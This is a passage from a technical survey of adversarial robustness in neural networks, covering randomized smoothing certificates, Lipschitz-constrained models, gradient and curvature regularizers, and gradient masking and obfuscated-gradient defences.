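p(x) = E[f(x + σZ)],

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise in each coordinate and the entries of Z are independent standard normal numbers. Even if f jumps, p is smooth. In a direction u of length 1, its slope is

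E[f(x + σZ)(u · Z)]/σ.

For a given p, this slope is largest if f equals 1 exactly where u · Z is largest. Let Φ and φ be the cumulative distribution function and density of the standard normal distribution, and let q = Φ⁻¹(p). The region u · Z > −q has probability p, and integrating zφ(z) from −q to infinity gives φ(q). The gradient norm of p is therefore at most φ(q)/σ. The slope of Φ⁻¹ at p is 1/φ(q), so by the chain rule, the gradient norm of Φ⁻¹(p(x)) is at most 1/σ. This bound depends only on the noise, however steep the original network is.

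If the top class has smoothed probability p_A and its closest competitor p_B, moving the input by r lowers Φ⁻¹(p_A) by at most r/σ and raises Φ⁻¹(p_B) by at most r/σ. The certified radius is therefore

(σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

which Cohen and co-authors proved in 2019. For σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, it is 0.64.

Differentiating p twice in the direction u gives E[f(x + σZ)((u · Z)² − 1)]/σ². This is largest when f is 1 where |u · Z| > 1 and 0 elsewhere, which gives 2φ(1)/σ², the Hessian bound of 0.48/σ² mentioned earlier. This bound on the curvature of p should allow a larger radius when the gradient of p at x is small.

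With two classes and p_A = 0.9, the usual radius is 1.28σ. Using the gradient of p can raise this by at most 28%, because even if the gradient is zero, some network has its boundary at 1.64σ. *Tight Second-Order Certificates for Randomized Smoothing* (Levine et al., 2020) derived the best possible certificate of this kind and found that the benefits were small. Errors in estimating the gradient from random samples reduce them further.

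Smoothing takes a lot of computation because nobody can compute p exactly for a large network. Hu and colleagues estimate that it takes thousands to tens of thousands of runs per image, so most evaluations have used 1,000 test images or fewer. The certificate can also be false, usually with a probability of at most 0.1%. At that risk, 1,000 runs that all agree establish only that p_A is at least 0.993, which limits the radius to 2.46σ. With 10,000 runs that all agree, the limit rises to 3.20σ. Increasing σ enlarges the radius for given probabilities, but it also makes the images harder to recognize.

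If these conditions are acceptable, smoothing gives much higher certified accuracy on ImageNet. In 2022, Carlini and co-authors reached 71% certified accuracy at radius 0.5 by removing the noise with a diffusion model before classification. The best LipNeXt reaches 41.2% at the much smaller radius of 0.14. Smoothing does better in this comparison partly because Carlini and co-authors used large networks pretrained on additional data.

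### Transformers with enforced bounds

Standard self-attention has no global Lipschitz constant, so a transformer with a built-in bound needs different components. One replacement computes attention weights from the squared distance between tokens instead of their dot product, but its Lipschitz bound worsens with sequence length. LipsFormer, a vision transformer from 2023, also replaces the normalization and residual connections. According to Brau and colleagues, no transformer has yet been certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks, and these designs have been more useful for stabilizing training than for certification.

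In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* (2025), Newhouse and co-authors enforced Lipschitz bounds on language models throughout training by limiting the norms of the weight matrices. They found that Muon, an optimizer whose updates have a fixed spectral norm, gave better accuracy for the same bound than the more common AdamW. A small model with a bound of 2 predicted the next token of Shakespeare's text with 60% accuracy. On internet text, a model with 145 million parameters and a bound of 10 reached 21% accuracy, compared with 39.4% for an ordinary model. To match the ordinary model, they had to let the bound rise to 10²⁶⁴.

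A bound that large is useless for certification, although the model's true constant may be far smaller. Distance between token vectors is also an awkward measure for text, because replacing one word can move a vector a long way. Brau and colleagues describe a method by Abad Rocamora and co-authors that measures distance in edits to the text and certifies robustness to a certain number of them.

### Network size and the law of robustness

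Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that fitting noisy data with a small Lipschitz constant requires many parameters. Suppose that a network has P parameters and trains on T examples with n inputs each, scaled to a length of about 1. If its mean squared training error is lower than the noise in the labels by some amount ε, then its Lipschitz constant is at least of the order of

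ε√(nT/P),

up to logarithmic factors and a factor that depends on the noise.

The proof compares the number of possible networks with the probability that any one of them fits the noise by chance. In n dimensions, with n large, a function with Lipschitz constant L typically varies by only about L/√n over most inputs. Its correlation with random label noise, averaged over T examples, is then about L/√(nT). Fitting the noise requires a correlation of order ε, which occurs with probability roughly exp(−ε²nT/L²). Ignoring logarithms, a network with P parameters has about e^P meaningfully different settings. One of these is likely to fit the noise only if P is at least ε²nT/L², and solving for L gives the bound.

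About T parameters are often enough to fit T labels, but a network of that size must have L of order √n. Keeping L from growing with n requires about nT parameters. That many are also roughly enough, because a network can give each training example its own small bump, which takes about n parameters to position. For CIFAR-10, nT is about 150 million, and for ImageNet at 224 by 224 pixels it is about 190 billion, almost a hundred times the size of the largest LipNeXt. These figures are rough because the theorem leaves out constants and logarithms.

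The theorem assumes that the data come from a distribution that satisfies isoperimetry, or from a mixture of such distributions. Isoperimetry means that every Lipschitz function is nearly constant over most of the data, as on a high-dimensional sphere. Real images vary in far fewer ways than their number of pixels suggests, so a smaller effective dimension should probably replace n. Without assuming isoperimetry, *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2023) proves a weaker bound of order √(T/P), which does not force L to be large once there are as many parameters as examples. Bubeck and Sellke also require the output to change at a limited rate as the weights change. Otherwise, a few extremely precise weights could encode the whole training set.

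The most serious objection to applying the law here is that it is about networks that fit label noise. A network that learns the underlying pattern and ignores the noise can be both small and smooth. The 1-Lipschitz networks on ImageNet, with clean test accuracies below 60%, may never fit their training data closely enough for the theorem to apply. The bound is also on the global Lipschitz constant, so a steep region far from real images could satisfy it without creating adversarial examples near those images.

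Having enough parameters does not ensure robustness. On CIFAR-10 without generated images, the LipNeXt model with 256 million parameters had lower certified accuracy at radius 108/255 than the one with 64 million.

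## Training methods that reduce gradient variation

A cheaper alternative to constraining every layer is to train an ordinary network with a penalty on large or fast-changing gradients. Such a penalty usually applies only at the training data, so it gives no certificate for other inputs. (Penalties on a provable curvature bound, as used by Singla and Feizi, are an exception.)

### Penalizing the input gradient

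Drucker and LeCun (1992) trained networks to minimize

ℓ(x) + λ‖∇ℓ(x)‖²,

where ℓ is the loss, the gradient is with respect to the input, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Ross and Doshi-Velez applied the idea to adversarial robustness in 2018. Training with this penalty means differentiating twice. Backpropagation first computes ∇ℓ(x), and a second round differentiates its length with respect to the weights.

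For ℓ∞ perturbations of size ε, the matching penalty is ε‖∇ℓ(x)‖₁, the most a perturbation could raise the loss if the loss were linear. In *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024) used this penalty to train a Swin transformer, a type of image classifier, on ImageNet. Each update took 5 passes through the network, compared with 2 for ordinary training and 8 for adversarial training with three PGD steps. They tested the networks with AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, some of which do not use gradients.

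| Training | Clean accuracy | Under attack, ε = 1/255 | ε = 2/255 | ε = 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.19% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient penalty | 77.78% | 72.04% | 66.20% | 51.58% |
| Adversarial | 77.20% | 72.46% | 67.38% | 56.12% |

The gradient penalty achieved 92% of the robust accuracy of adversarial training at ε = 4/255, although the network was not trained on perturbed images. The difference between the two methods grows with ε, as expected, because the penalty relies on a linear prediction.

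The penalty controls g at the training inputs but not β. For example, the loss 1 − cos(kx) has zero gradient at x = 0 for every k, so the penalty there is zero. With k = 100, the second derivative at that point is 10,000, and the loss rises from 0 to its maximum of 2 over a distance of about 0.03.

Whether this weakness matters in practice seems to depend on the activation function. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues compared a ResNet-50's original ReLUs with GELUs, which are smooth. With GELUs, the gradient penalty gave almost the same clean and robust accuracy as adversarial training. With ReLUs, clean accuracy fell sharply and robust accuracy barely rose. One possible reason is that in a ReLU network with one hidden layer, the biases affect the gradient of a score only through which neurons are active. A small change in a neuron's bias moves its kink but does not change that gradient, so the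 penalty does little to move kinks away from the data.

### CURE and the curvature of adversarially trained networks

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, measured how adversarial training changes the Hessian of the loss with respect to the input. They took ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 or SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and trained them for a few more epochs on adversarial examples. At 100 random test images, the original networks had a few large Hessian eigenvalues and many small ones. After this training, the large eigenvalues were much smaller.

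Adversarial training also made a single-step attack nearly as effective as a multi-step one. At ε = 4/255 on CIFAR-10, the original network had an accuracy of 38.0% under FGSM but 0.2% under PGD with 20 steps. After adversarial training, the figures were 61.0% and 56.9%. Recomputing the gradient 20 times therefore helped the attacker little, which suggests that the loss had become nearly linear along the attack's path.

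To find out whether the lower curvature was responsible for the robustness, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues penalized curvature without training on adversarial examples. Their method, CURE, starts from an already trained network and minimizes the loss plus a multiple of

‖∇ℓ(x + hz) − ∇ℓ(x)‖²,

where z is a direction of length 1 and h is a small distance. Divided by h², this approximates ‖Hz‖². Because h is not infinitesimal, the penalty can also detect a jump in the gradient of a ReLU network, if the kink lies between x and x + hz.

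CURE uses one direction z per image, the sign of the loss gradient scaled to length 1, because the gradient itself tends to point in a direction of high curvature. On CIFAR-10, the average cosine of the angle between the gradient and the most curved direction was 0.43 before adversarial training and 0.90 after, compared with about 0.02 for random directions. Averaging ‖Hz‖² over random Gaussian directions would waste computation because it would penalize all eigenvalues of H equally, and most of them are already small.

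The following accuracies are for CIFAR-10, with 20 steps of PGD at ε = 8/255.

| Network and images | Ordinary training | CURE | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, clean | 94.9% | 81.2% | 79.4% |
| ResNet-18, PGD | 0.0% | 36.3% | 43.7% |
| Wide ResNet, clean | 94.6% | 83.1% | 87.3% |
| Wide ResNet, PGD | 0.0% | 41.4% | 45.8% |

CURE needs two backward passes per update, compared with around ten for a strong attack during adversarial training, and it ran for only 20 epochs. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues concluded that reduced curvature helps make adversarially trained networks robust, rather than being a by-product. However, the CURE penalty does not isolate curvature. Halving the gradient everywhere would divide the penalty by four, even though the gradient would change just as quickly relative to its size.

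### Penalizing the worst linearity error

CURE checks the gradient in one direction. Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, instead search the whole ball for the perturbation where the linear prediction is worst. They define

γ = max |ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) − δ · ∇ℓ(x)|,

where the maximum is over all δ of ℓ∞ size at most ε. This is the largest local linearity error in the ball. (It is unrelated to the γ used earlier for the Lipschitz constant of the Hessian.)

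The motivation was a failure of adversarial training that saves compute by using few steps of projected gradient descent (PGD). In training on CIFAR-10 with one or two PGD steps, γ rose to around 10, and the strongest attack reduced accuracy to zero. With four or more steps, γ was around 0.1 and accuracy under the same attack was about 46%.

The local linearity regularizer (LLR) adds two terms to the loss:

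λγ + μ|δ* · ∇ℓ(x)|,

where δ* is the perturbation with the largest linearity error. To find δ*, the algorithm takes a few steps of PGD, but on the linearity error instead of the loss.

By the definition of γ, every δ in the ball satisfies

ℓ(x + δ) ≤ ℓ(x) + |δ · ∇ℓ(x)| + γ.

A small gradient and a small γ together therefore limit the adversarial loss. Qin and colleagues also argue that a small γ is enough by itself, using a quadratic approximation of the loss. A simpler and exact argument uses only the fact that the loss is never negative. Consider the perturbation that lowers the linear prediction most, to ℓ(x) − ε‖∇ℓ(x)‖₁. The true loss there is at least zero and exceeds the prediction by at most γ, so

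ε‖∇ℓ(x)‖₁ ≤ ℓ(x) + γ.

Substituting this into the earlier bound limits the adversarial loss to 2ℓ(x) + 2γ. For example, if ℓ(x) and γ are both 0.1, the adversarial loss is at most 0.4, so the correct class has a probability of at least 67% throughout the ball. This would be a certificate if γ were known exactly, but the inner search gives only a lower estimate of γ because it can miss the worst perturbation.

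Removing the explicit gradient term lowered robust accuracy from 51.1% to 49.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 47.0% to 41.3% on ImageNet.

Qin and colleagues compared LLR with other methods on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. They trained a large Wide ResNet with softplus activations for each method. One of the other methods was TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that penalizes differences between the predictions for clean and perturbed images. Their strongest attack targets each incorrect class in turn, with 200 steps and 20 random starting points.

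| Training | Clean | 20-step attack | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 85.27% | 57.94% | 49.79% |
| CURE | 84.45% | 49.41% | 45.51% |
| TRADES | 88.11% | 53.03% | 50.53% |
| LLR | 86.28% | 56.44% | 52.81% |

Adversarial training ranks first under the weaker attack but third under the strongest one. LLR used 15 inner steps here, so it lacked the advantage of a search that needs very little compute.

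LLR reduced training time much more on ImageNet. At ε = 4/255, LLR with two inner steps trained in 7 hours, compared with 36 hours for adversarial training with 30 steps on the same hardware. It also had higher accuracy under attack, 47.0% compared with 39.7%. These accuracies come from 1,000 test images, so each has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, much less than the difference between them. At ε = 16/255, LLR's accuracy under attack was 6.1%, slightly below that of adversarial training, and its clean accuracy was 13 percentage points lower.

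Li and Yu added a similar linearity penalty to adversarial training with a single attack step, to prevent catastrophic overfitting, in which the network suddenly loses all its robustness to PGD. Their best network had an accuracy of 50.9% on CIFAR-10 under PGD with 50 steps, compared with 49.0% for TRADES, but under the stronger AutoAttack it fell slightly behind, with 45.8% to TRADES's 46.4%. Their method took 45 minutes to train, compared with 22 hours for TRADES.

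The early results for CURE mostly held up as well. For the Wide ResNet, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that 100 PGD steps lowered accuracy only from 41.4% to 41.1%, and that a gradient-free attack was less successful than PGD. When Qin and colleagues attacked a published CURE network, its accuracy fell from 39.8% under a 20-step attack to 37.6% under their strongest attack. The published adversarially trained network fell further, from 48.9% to 44.5%. All these CIFAR-10 figures are far below the 74% that Bartoldson and colleagues reached in 2024.

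### Penalizing the input Hessian directly

Mustafa and colleagues penalize the norms of the gradient and the Hessian of each score difference. The Hessian H of an image classifier is too large to compute in full, but computing the product Hv for a single vector v takes about as much computation as backpropagation. Their algorithm starts with a random v and takes ten gradient steps to increase ‖Hv‖, rescaling v to length 1 after each. It then updates the weights to reduce ‖Hv‖, treating v as fixed. Danskin's theorem justifies treating v as fixed if v is the true maximizer, because the derivative of the maximum with respect to the weights then equals the derivative of ‖Hv‖ at that v.

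Each competing class needs its own search, so with ten classes every update requires 90 such steps per image. The penalty also measures curvature only at x, on the assumption that the Hessian is similar throughout the ball. For a ReLU network, the penalty would be zero at almost every input.

Mustafa and colleagues tested the Hessian penalty only on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. On MNIST, it improved on Hein and Andriushchenko's gradient penalty only for perturbations larger than 4.0, a very large change for images of this size. On Fashion-MNIST, it also outperformed the gradient penalty, but adversarial training did better for perturbations up to 4.0. Mustafa and colleagues call the evaluation preliminary, and it does not show that the method works on harder datasets.

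### Low-curvature activations in adversarial training

Choosing an activation function with a small second derivative can also reduce curvature. Singla, Singla and colleagues (2021), in *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, tested this with the function z · sigmoid(bz), whose largest second derivative is b/2. They trained a ResNet-18 adversarially on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255 and measured its accuracy under PGD attack at the end of training.

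| b | Largest second derivative | Robust training accuracy | Robust test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 47.0% | 45.2% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 56.2% | 48.9% |
| 2 | 1 | 69.7% | 49.6% |
| 4 | 2 | 83.0% | 49.9% |
| 10 | 5 | 89.2% | 50.6% |

Lower curvature almost eliminated the gap between training and test accuracy, but mainly by making the network fit the training data less well. Robust test accuracy rose with curvature throughout the table. Singla and colleagues motivate their work with the theory behind CURE, in which lower curvature increases robustness if everything else stays the same, but in this experiment the fit to the training data also changed.

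On CIFAR-100, the activation with b = 1 had a robust test accuracy of 24.3% at the end of training, compared with 18.8% for the ReLU. But the ReLU network had been more accurate earlier in training. Stopping each network at its best point gave 25.8% and 25.9%, so low curvature limited the later decline without raising the peak.

*Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) also studies the same property of activations. However, its analysis of the loss uses the Hessian with respect to the weights, which does not measure how fast the input gradient changes.

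### Low-curvature networks

Srinivas and colleagues tried to reduce normalized curvature at every input, not just at the training data. For a chain of functions of one variable, the chain rule gives

C ≤ Σᵢ Cᵢ |f₁′| ⋯ |fᵢ₋₁′|,

where Cᵢ is the normalized curvature of function i, and the slopes are those of the functions before it. A linear layer has no curvature, so the bound depends on the curvature of the activations and on how much the earlier layers stretch the input.

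Srinivas and colleagues state a similar bound for whole networks, with an additional factor for each layer's width. This bound does not hold in general, because the neurons' contributions can cancel in the gradient without cancelling in the Hessian. For example, softplus(x) + softplus(−x) has zero slope and a second derivative of ½ at x = 0, so its normalized curvature there is infinite, but the stated bound is at most 2.83. Adding a small constant to the gradient norm, as they do, does not make the bound valid. The composition rule for β still gives a reason to limit the same quantities, since it also combines the curvature of the activations with the Lipschitz constants of the layers.

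Their networks differ from a standard ResNet in three ways:

- **Centered softplus.** The activation is ln((1 + e^{kz})/2)/k, where training adjusts the sharpness k. Its normalized curvature is at most k. A large k gives almost a ReLU, and as k approaches zero the function approaches the straight line z/2. Ordinary softplus grows without limit as k approaches zero, because its value at z = 0 is ln(2)/k. Subtracting this value keeps the output at zero however many activations follow one another.
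- **Normalized weights.** Each convolutional or dense layer has a spectral norm of 1.
- **Constrained batch normalization.** Batch normalization divides each channel by its standard deviation, so it strongly amplifies channels that vary little. The modified layer scales its output down whenever its Lipschitz constant would exceed a learned limit γ. Fixing the constant at 1 made training fail or diverge.

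Training then adds the penalty

λ₁ Σ kᵢ + λ₂ Σ ln γⱼ

to the loss. The bound multiplies the layers' Lipschitz constants, and their product could grow exponentially with depth. Adding their logarithms avoids this and keeps the penalty stable. The penalty does not depend on the data, so it requires no second differentiation. An epoch took about 160 seconds, compared with 100 for standard training, 270 for a gradient penalty and 500 for CURE or adversarial training.

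On CIFAR-100, the new design reduced the average normalized curvature from 271 to 69 without a meaningful loss of accuracy. Centered softplus alone was enough to reduce it to 57, and constrained batch normalization alone reduced it to 66, but normalizing the weights alone raised it to 359. Srinivas and colleagues suggest that this is because ordinary batch normalization compensates for the limit on the weights.

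Adding a gradient penalty produced the networks mentioned earlier that had a normalized curvature of 25. The gradients of these networks changed about ten times less under random noise, relative to their length, than those of standard networks. This matters for attribution methods, which use gradients or related quantities to estimate how much each input contributed to a prediction.

*Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) also links stable attributions to low input curvature. It divides each Hessian eigenvalue by √(1 + g²), where g is the gradient norm. The result is close to normalized curvature where the gradient is steep, and it stays finite where the gradient is zero. An explicit curvature penalty and an implicit method based on different learning rates both gave more localized attention patterns than the other methods compared, but the explicit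 penalty took substantially more computation.

Srinivas and colleagues also found that average gradient and Hessian norms were more than ten times larger on test images than on training images, even with a gradient penalty. Checking gradients only on training images can therefore make a network look much less sensitive than it is on new images. Normalized curvature, by contrast, was almost the same on both sets.

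### Does low curvature cause robustness?

Experiments by Srinivas and colleagues help separate the effect of curvature from that of the gradient. All the networks below are ResNet-18s for CIFAR-100 with clean accuracies between 76% and 78%. The first attack is PGD with a Euclidean perturbation of length 0.2, and the second is a targeted version of PGD that adjusts its own step size.

| Training | Gradient norm | Hessian norm | Normalized curvature | Accuracy under PGD | Accuracy under targeted attack |
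|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 19.7 | 6,062 | 271 | 16.1% | 22.1% |
| Low-curvature design | 22.0 | 1,144 | 69 | 17.7% | 23.7% |
| Gradient penalty | 8.9 | 777 | 89 | 38.1% | 50.3% |
| CURE | 8.9 | 979 | 116 | 39.0% | 50.1% |
| Low-curvature design and gradient penalty | 9.9 | 154 | 25 | 42.7% | 52.5% |
| Adversarial | 8.0 | 501 | 64 | 45.0% | 55.2% |

The low-curvature design alone cut the Hessian norm to a fifth but slightly raised the gradient norm and barely improved robustness. CURE had a similar Hessian norm but less than half the gradient norm, and its accuracy under PGD was 21 points higher. Its gradient norm and robustness closely matched those of the gradient penalty. Much of CURE's success may therefore come from the smaller gradient, which weakens the original argument that reduced curvature was the cause.

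Low curvature alone does so little here because the gradient is still large. With a gradient norm of 19.7, a step of length 0.2 would raise the loss by 3.9 even if the loss had no curvature, which would divide the probability of the correct class by about 50. With a gradient norm of 8.9, the linear increase is only 1.8, so a further increase due to curvature can determine whether the attack succeeds.

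The results Srinivas and colleagues got by combining the two methods are consistent with this. Compared with the gradient penalty alone, the combination had a slightly larger gradient norm but less than a third of the normalized curvature. Accuracy rose by 4.6 points under PGD and by 2.2 points under the targeted attack. Low curvature therefore appears to increase robustness when the gradient is already small, but much less than reducing the gradient does.

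The evidence does not show that a small gradient is enough without low curvature. The gradient penalty also reduced the Hessian norm from 6,062 to 777, perhaps because part of the Hessian of the loss is proportional to the square of the score gradients. No network in the table combines a small gradient norm with the original curvature. The gradient penalty failed in the ResNet-50 with ReLUs, which suggests that smoothness matters too, but Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues judged the failure by accuracy and did not measure curvature.

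All the values in the table are averages over test images, so they can hide a minority of images with very large gradients. They are also measured only at the images themselves, while an attack depends on the gradient along its whole path. A more decisive experiment would hold the distribution of gradient norms fixed, vary only how fast the gradient changes within the attack radius, and test the resulting networks with attacks that do not rely on gradients.

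## Gradient masking as small gradients with high curvature nearby

A gradient-based attack can fail because no adversarial example is within reach, or because the gradients do not lead to the ones that are. In the second case, the network only looks robust. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016) introduced the term gradient masking for defences that leave a model without useful gradients. Its example is a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the class of the most similar training example. The classifier's output is constant except where it jumps from one class to another, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere, even close to a jump.

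*Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (2018), a critique of a robustness estimate based on sampled gradients, defines gradient masking more broadly. Its definition includes small or noisy gradients, gradients that point in the wrong direction, and gradients combined with a poorly conditioned Hessian, meaning one with far more curvature in some directions than in others.

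Masking gives little protection because an attacker does not need the target model's own gradients. Papernot and colleagues queried the target for labels, trained a substitute network on them, and then attacked the substitute. Many of the resulting adversarial examples also fooled the target.

### The curvature that masking requires

Let h be the predicted class's score minus one competitor's, with value m and gradient length g at x. Suppose that this competitor ties or wins at some point at distance r. The value of h there is at most zero, but a curvature bound β guarantees that it is at least m − gr − ½βr². Both can be true only if

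β ≥ 2(m − gr)/r².

For m = 5, g = 0.1 and r = 0.25, β must be at least 159. The safe distance estimated from the gradient alone is m/g = 50, which is 200 times too large. For h to fall by 5 over a distance of 0.25, its average slope must be 20, so the gradient somewhere on the path is at least 200 times as long as at x. If the slope stays at 0.1 for the first 0.2 and the rest of the drop happens in the last 0.05, the minimum β rises to 3,980.

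Proving that β is below 159 within distance 0.25 would therefore rule out this adversarial example. With β = 10, the certified radius against this competitor is 0.99. Without a curvature bound, a small gradient does not rule out any adversarial example. Whether β is small depends on the scale of the scores. ReLU networks have no finite β, but their gradients must still reach a length of 20 somewhere on the path.

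Large gradients can mislead an attack too. Suppose the linear approximation predicts that a step of length r against the gradient crosses the boundary, but h is still positive after the step. Then β must exceed 2(gr − m)/r². With m = 5, g = 100 and r = 0.25, this bound is 640. This case requires high curvature, as the small-gradient case does, but the gradient at the data is large.

### Saturation of the loss

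Attacks usually follow the gradient of the loss, which can almost vanish even when the margin h is linear. With two classes, the loss is ln(1 + e^{−h}), and its gradient is −∇h/(1 + e^h). At a margin of 20, the loss gradient is about 2 × 10⁻⁹ times as large as the gradient of h.

The score difference h(x) = 20 − 80x is linear, so m/g at x = 0 gives the exact distance to the boundary, 0.25. The slope of the loss at x = 0 is only 1.6 × 10⁻⁷, so extrapolating linearly would put the boundary, where the loss is 0.69, about 4 million away. The extrapolation is so far off because the loss has high curvature nearby, with a second derivative that rises from almost zero at x = 0 to 1,600 at the boundary.

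In exact arithmetic, this would not stop FGSM, because it uses only the signs of the derivatives. But 32-bit arithmetic rounds the correct class's probability, 1 − 2 × 10⁻⁹, to 1. If software computes the loss's derivative with respect to that class's score as the probability minus 1, the result is zero, and the score no longer contributes to the attack's direction. At margins above about 104, the competitor's probability also rounds to zero, so the whole gradient is zero. Differentiating h instead of the loss avoids the problem.

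Saturation is a likely reason for the apparent success of defensive distillation, an early defence that divides the scores by a temperature T during training and omits the division afterwards. With T = 10, a margin of 2 during training becomes 20 in use, and the factor in the loss gradient falls from 0.12 to 2 × 10⁻⁹. Papernot and colleagues tested this defence on MNIST with temperatures of 5, 10 and 100. FGSM failed when they computed the gradient on the distilled network but succeeded at every temperature when they computed it on a substitute. They suggested that distillation shrinks the gradients near the training points, while the substitute still has the gradients that the attack needs.

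### Obfuscated gradients

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) uses "obfuscated gradients" for the narrower case where a defence's design makes masking unavoidable. It identifies three causes, each of which breaks a different assumption behind the curvature bounds.

Non-differentiable steps violate the assumption that β is finite. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so with ten levels 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. The encoding is constant between thresholds, so its derivative is zero there. It jumps at the thresholds, so the network has neither a finite β nor a finite Lipschitz constant with respect to the original pixels. Athalye and colleagues call such gradients shattered, a term that also covers gradients that are wrong because of numerical instability.

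With a randomized defence, an attacker may compute the gradient of a single random draw of the function instead of the gradient of its average. Suppose the slope of a score is 43 or −37 with equal probability. The average slope is 3, but half of the draws have the opposite sign. The averaged function can still have a small β, as it does in randomized smoothing. The certificates from randomized smoothing apply to the averaged function and do not depend on attacks failing.

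The third cause is a very long computation, typically a defence that runs a network repeatedly to clean up the image before classifying it. The chain rule multiplies the derivatives of all the steps. Over 50 steps, the product is about 10⁻¹⁵ if each derivative is 0.5 and about 10¹⁵ if each is 2. A finite β may exist in both cases, but in the first the gradient can be too small to use. In the second, β can grow roughly as the square of the gradient, so the distance g/β over which the gradient's direction is reliable can shrink to around 10⁻¹⁵.

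### The 2018 study

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference. All nine papers claimed robustness against attackers with full access to the network, and none offered a certificate. Seven of the defences relied on obfuscated gradients. Athalye and colleagues developed new attacks that defeated six of these completely and the seventh partially.

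The attacks restored a usable gradient in a different way for each cause. They replaced non-differentiable steps with smooth approximations when computing derivatives, averaged gradients over many random draws, and reformulated the search to avoid differentiating through a long chain of steps. The table lists four of the defences that failed completely.

| Defence | Dataset | Source of obfuscation | Accuracy under the defenders' attack | Accuracy under the new attack |
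|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | Non-differentiable step | 50% | 0% |
| Image transformations | ImageNet | Non-differentiable steps, randomness | Over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | Randomness | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | Long computation | 46% | 9% |

The partial success was against Defense-GAN, a defence for MNIST that replaces each image with a similar one from a generative model. The attack succeeded on 45% of images.

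The two defences that did not rely on obfuscated gradients were the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues and a variant of it. Adding thermometer encoding to adversarial training lowered accuracy under the new attack from 47% to 30%. The encoding's designers had reported 80% accuracy under attack. They had intended it to break the linear behaviour that Goodfellow and colleagues blamed for adversarial examples, but it made the gradient useless without removing the adversarial examples.

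Masking continued to appear in published defences after 2018. Gomes (2022), in *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, tested two from 2019 and 2020, Feature Scatter and Adversarial Interpolation, on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. Their accuracies were 67.5% and 73.5% under PGD but only 39% under AutoAttack. (All of these accuracies are multiples of half a percentage point, which suggests a sample of about 200 images, so differences of a few points mean little.)

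### Catastrophic overfitting

Training can also mask a network's gradients unintentionally. Adversarial training with FGSM takes much less computation than with PGD, but it reduces the loss only at the point that FGSM reaches. Training can lower that loss by making the network robust, or by changing its gradient so that FGSM lands on a harmless point.

For example, suppose the attack takes a step of 0.1 and the loss at distance t along it is 800t(0.1 − t). The slope at the start is 80, so the linear prediction for the end of the step is 8. The true loss there is zero. The loss reaches its maximum of 2 halfway along the step, and training on the end point alone does not reduce this maximum.

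In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) observed the onset of this kind of failure while training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with FGSM at ε = 8/255. Around epoch 23, test accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to zero, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Until then, the average loss under PGD had never exceeded the loss under FGSM by more than 5%.

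They measured local linearity by gradient alignment, the average cosine of the angle between the loss gradient at an image x and the gradient at a random point in the ℓ∞ ball around x. Within the same epoch, the alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05, which means the angle grew from about 18 degrees to a nearly perpendicular 87 degrees.

In this form of masking, the gradients at the data are large. Gomes found that the average loss gradient on test images was 17 times as long in a catastrophically overfitted network as in a network with the same type of training that had not collapsed. Along the gradient direction, the loss of masked networks rose steeply close to the image and then fell rapidly, as in the example above. A network trained with FGSM at ε = 16/255 correctly classified 71% of clean images, 88.5% of images after an FGSM attack of that size, and none after a PGD attack.

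Andriushchenko and Flammarion reproduced the failure in a shallow network with a single convolutional layer of four filters. One filter became an edge detector that strongly amplified small noise, so a slight change to the image switched many of its ReLUs on or off. Setting that filter to zero raised the gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. They also proved that the alignment is at least 0.5 in a very wide random network of this type, so the misalignment must develop during training. In deep networks, they could not trace the misalignment to particular filters.

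### Keeping the gradients aligned

Wong and co-authors, who named catastrophic overfitting in 2020, proposed starting FGSM from a random point in the ball, which they thought helped by making the training examples more diverse. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this explanation by moving every PGD perturbation to a corner of the ball, where each pixel changes by exactly ε. This reduced diversity but did not lower robust accuracy, which was 50.6%, compared with 50.5% for ordinary PGD training.

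They think the random start helps because it shortens the average perturbation, which improves the linear approximation. At Wong and co-authors' recommended settings, the perturbation is typically 11% shorter in Euclidean length than an FGSM perturbation, which lowers the bound ½β‖δ‖² on the linearity error by 21%. When training was stopped before any collapse, reducing the FGSM step from 8/255 to 7/255 without any randomness gave 45.4% robust accuracy, almost the same as the 45.6% with a random start. The random start only postpones collapse, since networks trained with it still collapsed at ε = 10/255.

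As a more direct remedy, Andriushchenko and Flammarion proposed GradAlign, which adds a multiple of

1 − cos(∇ℓ(x), ∇ℓ(x + η))

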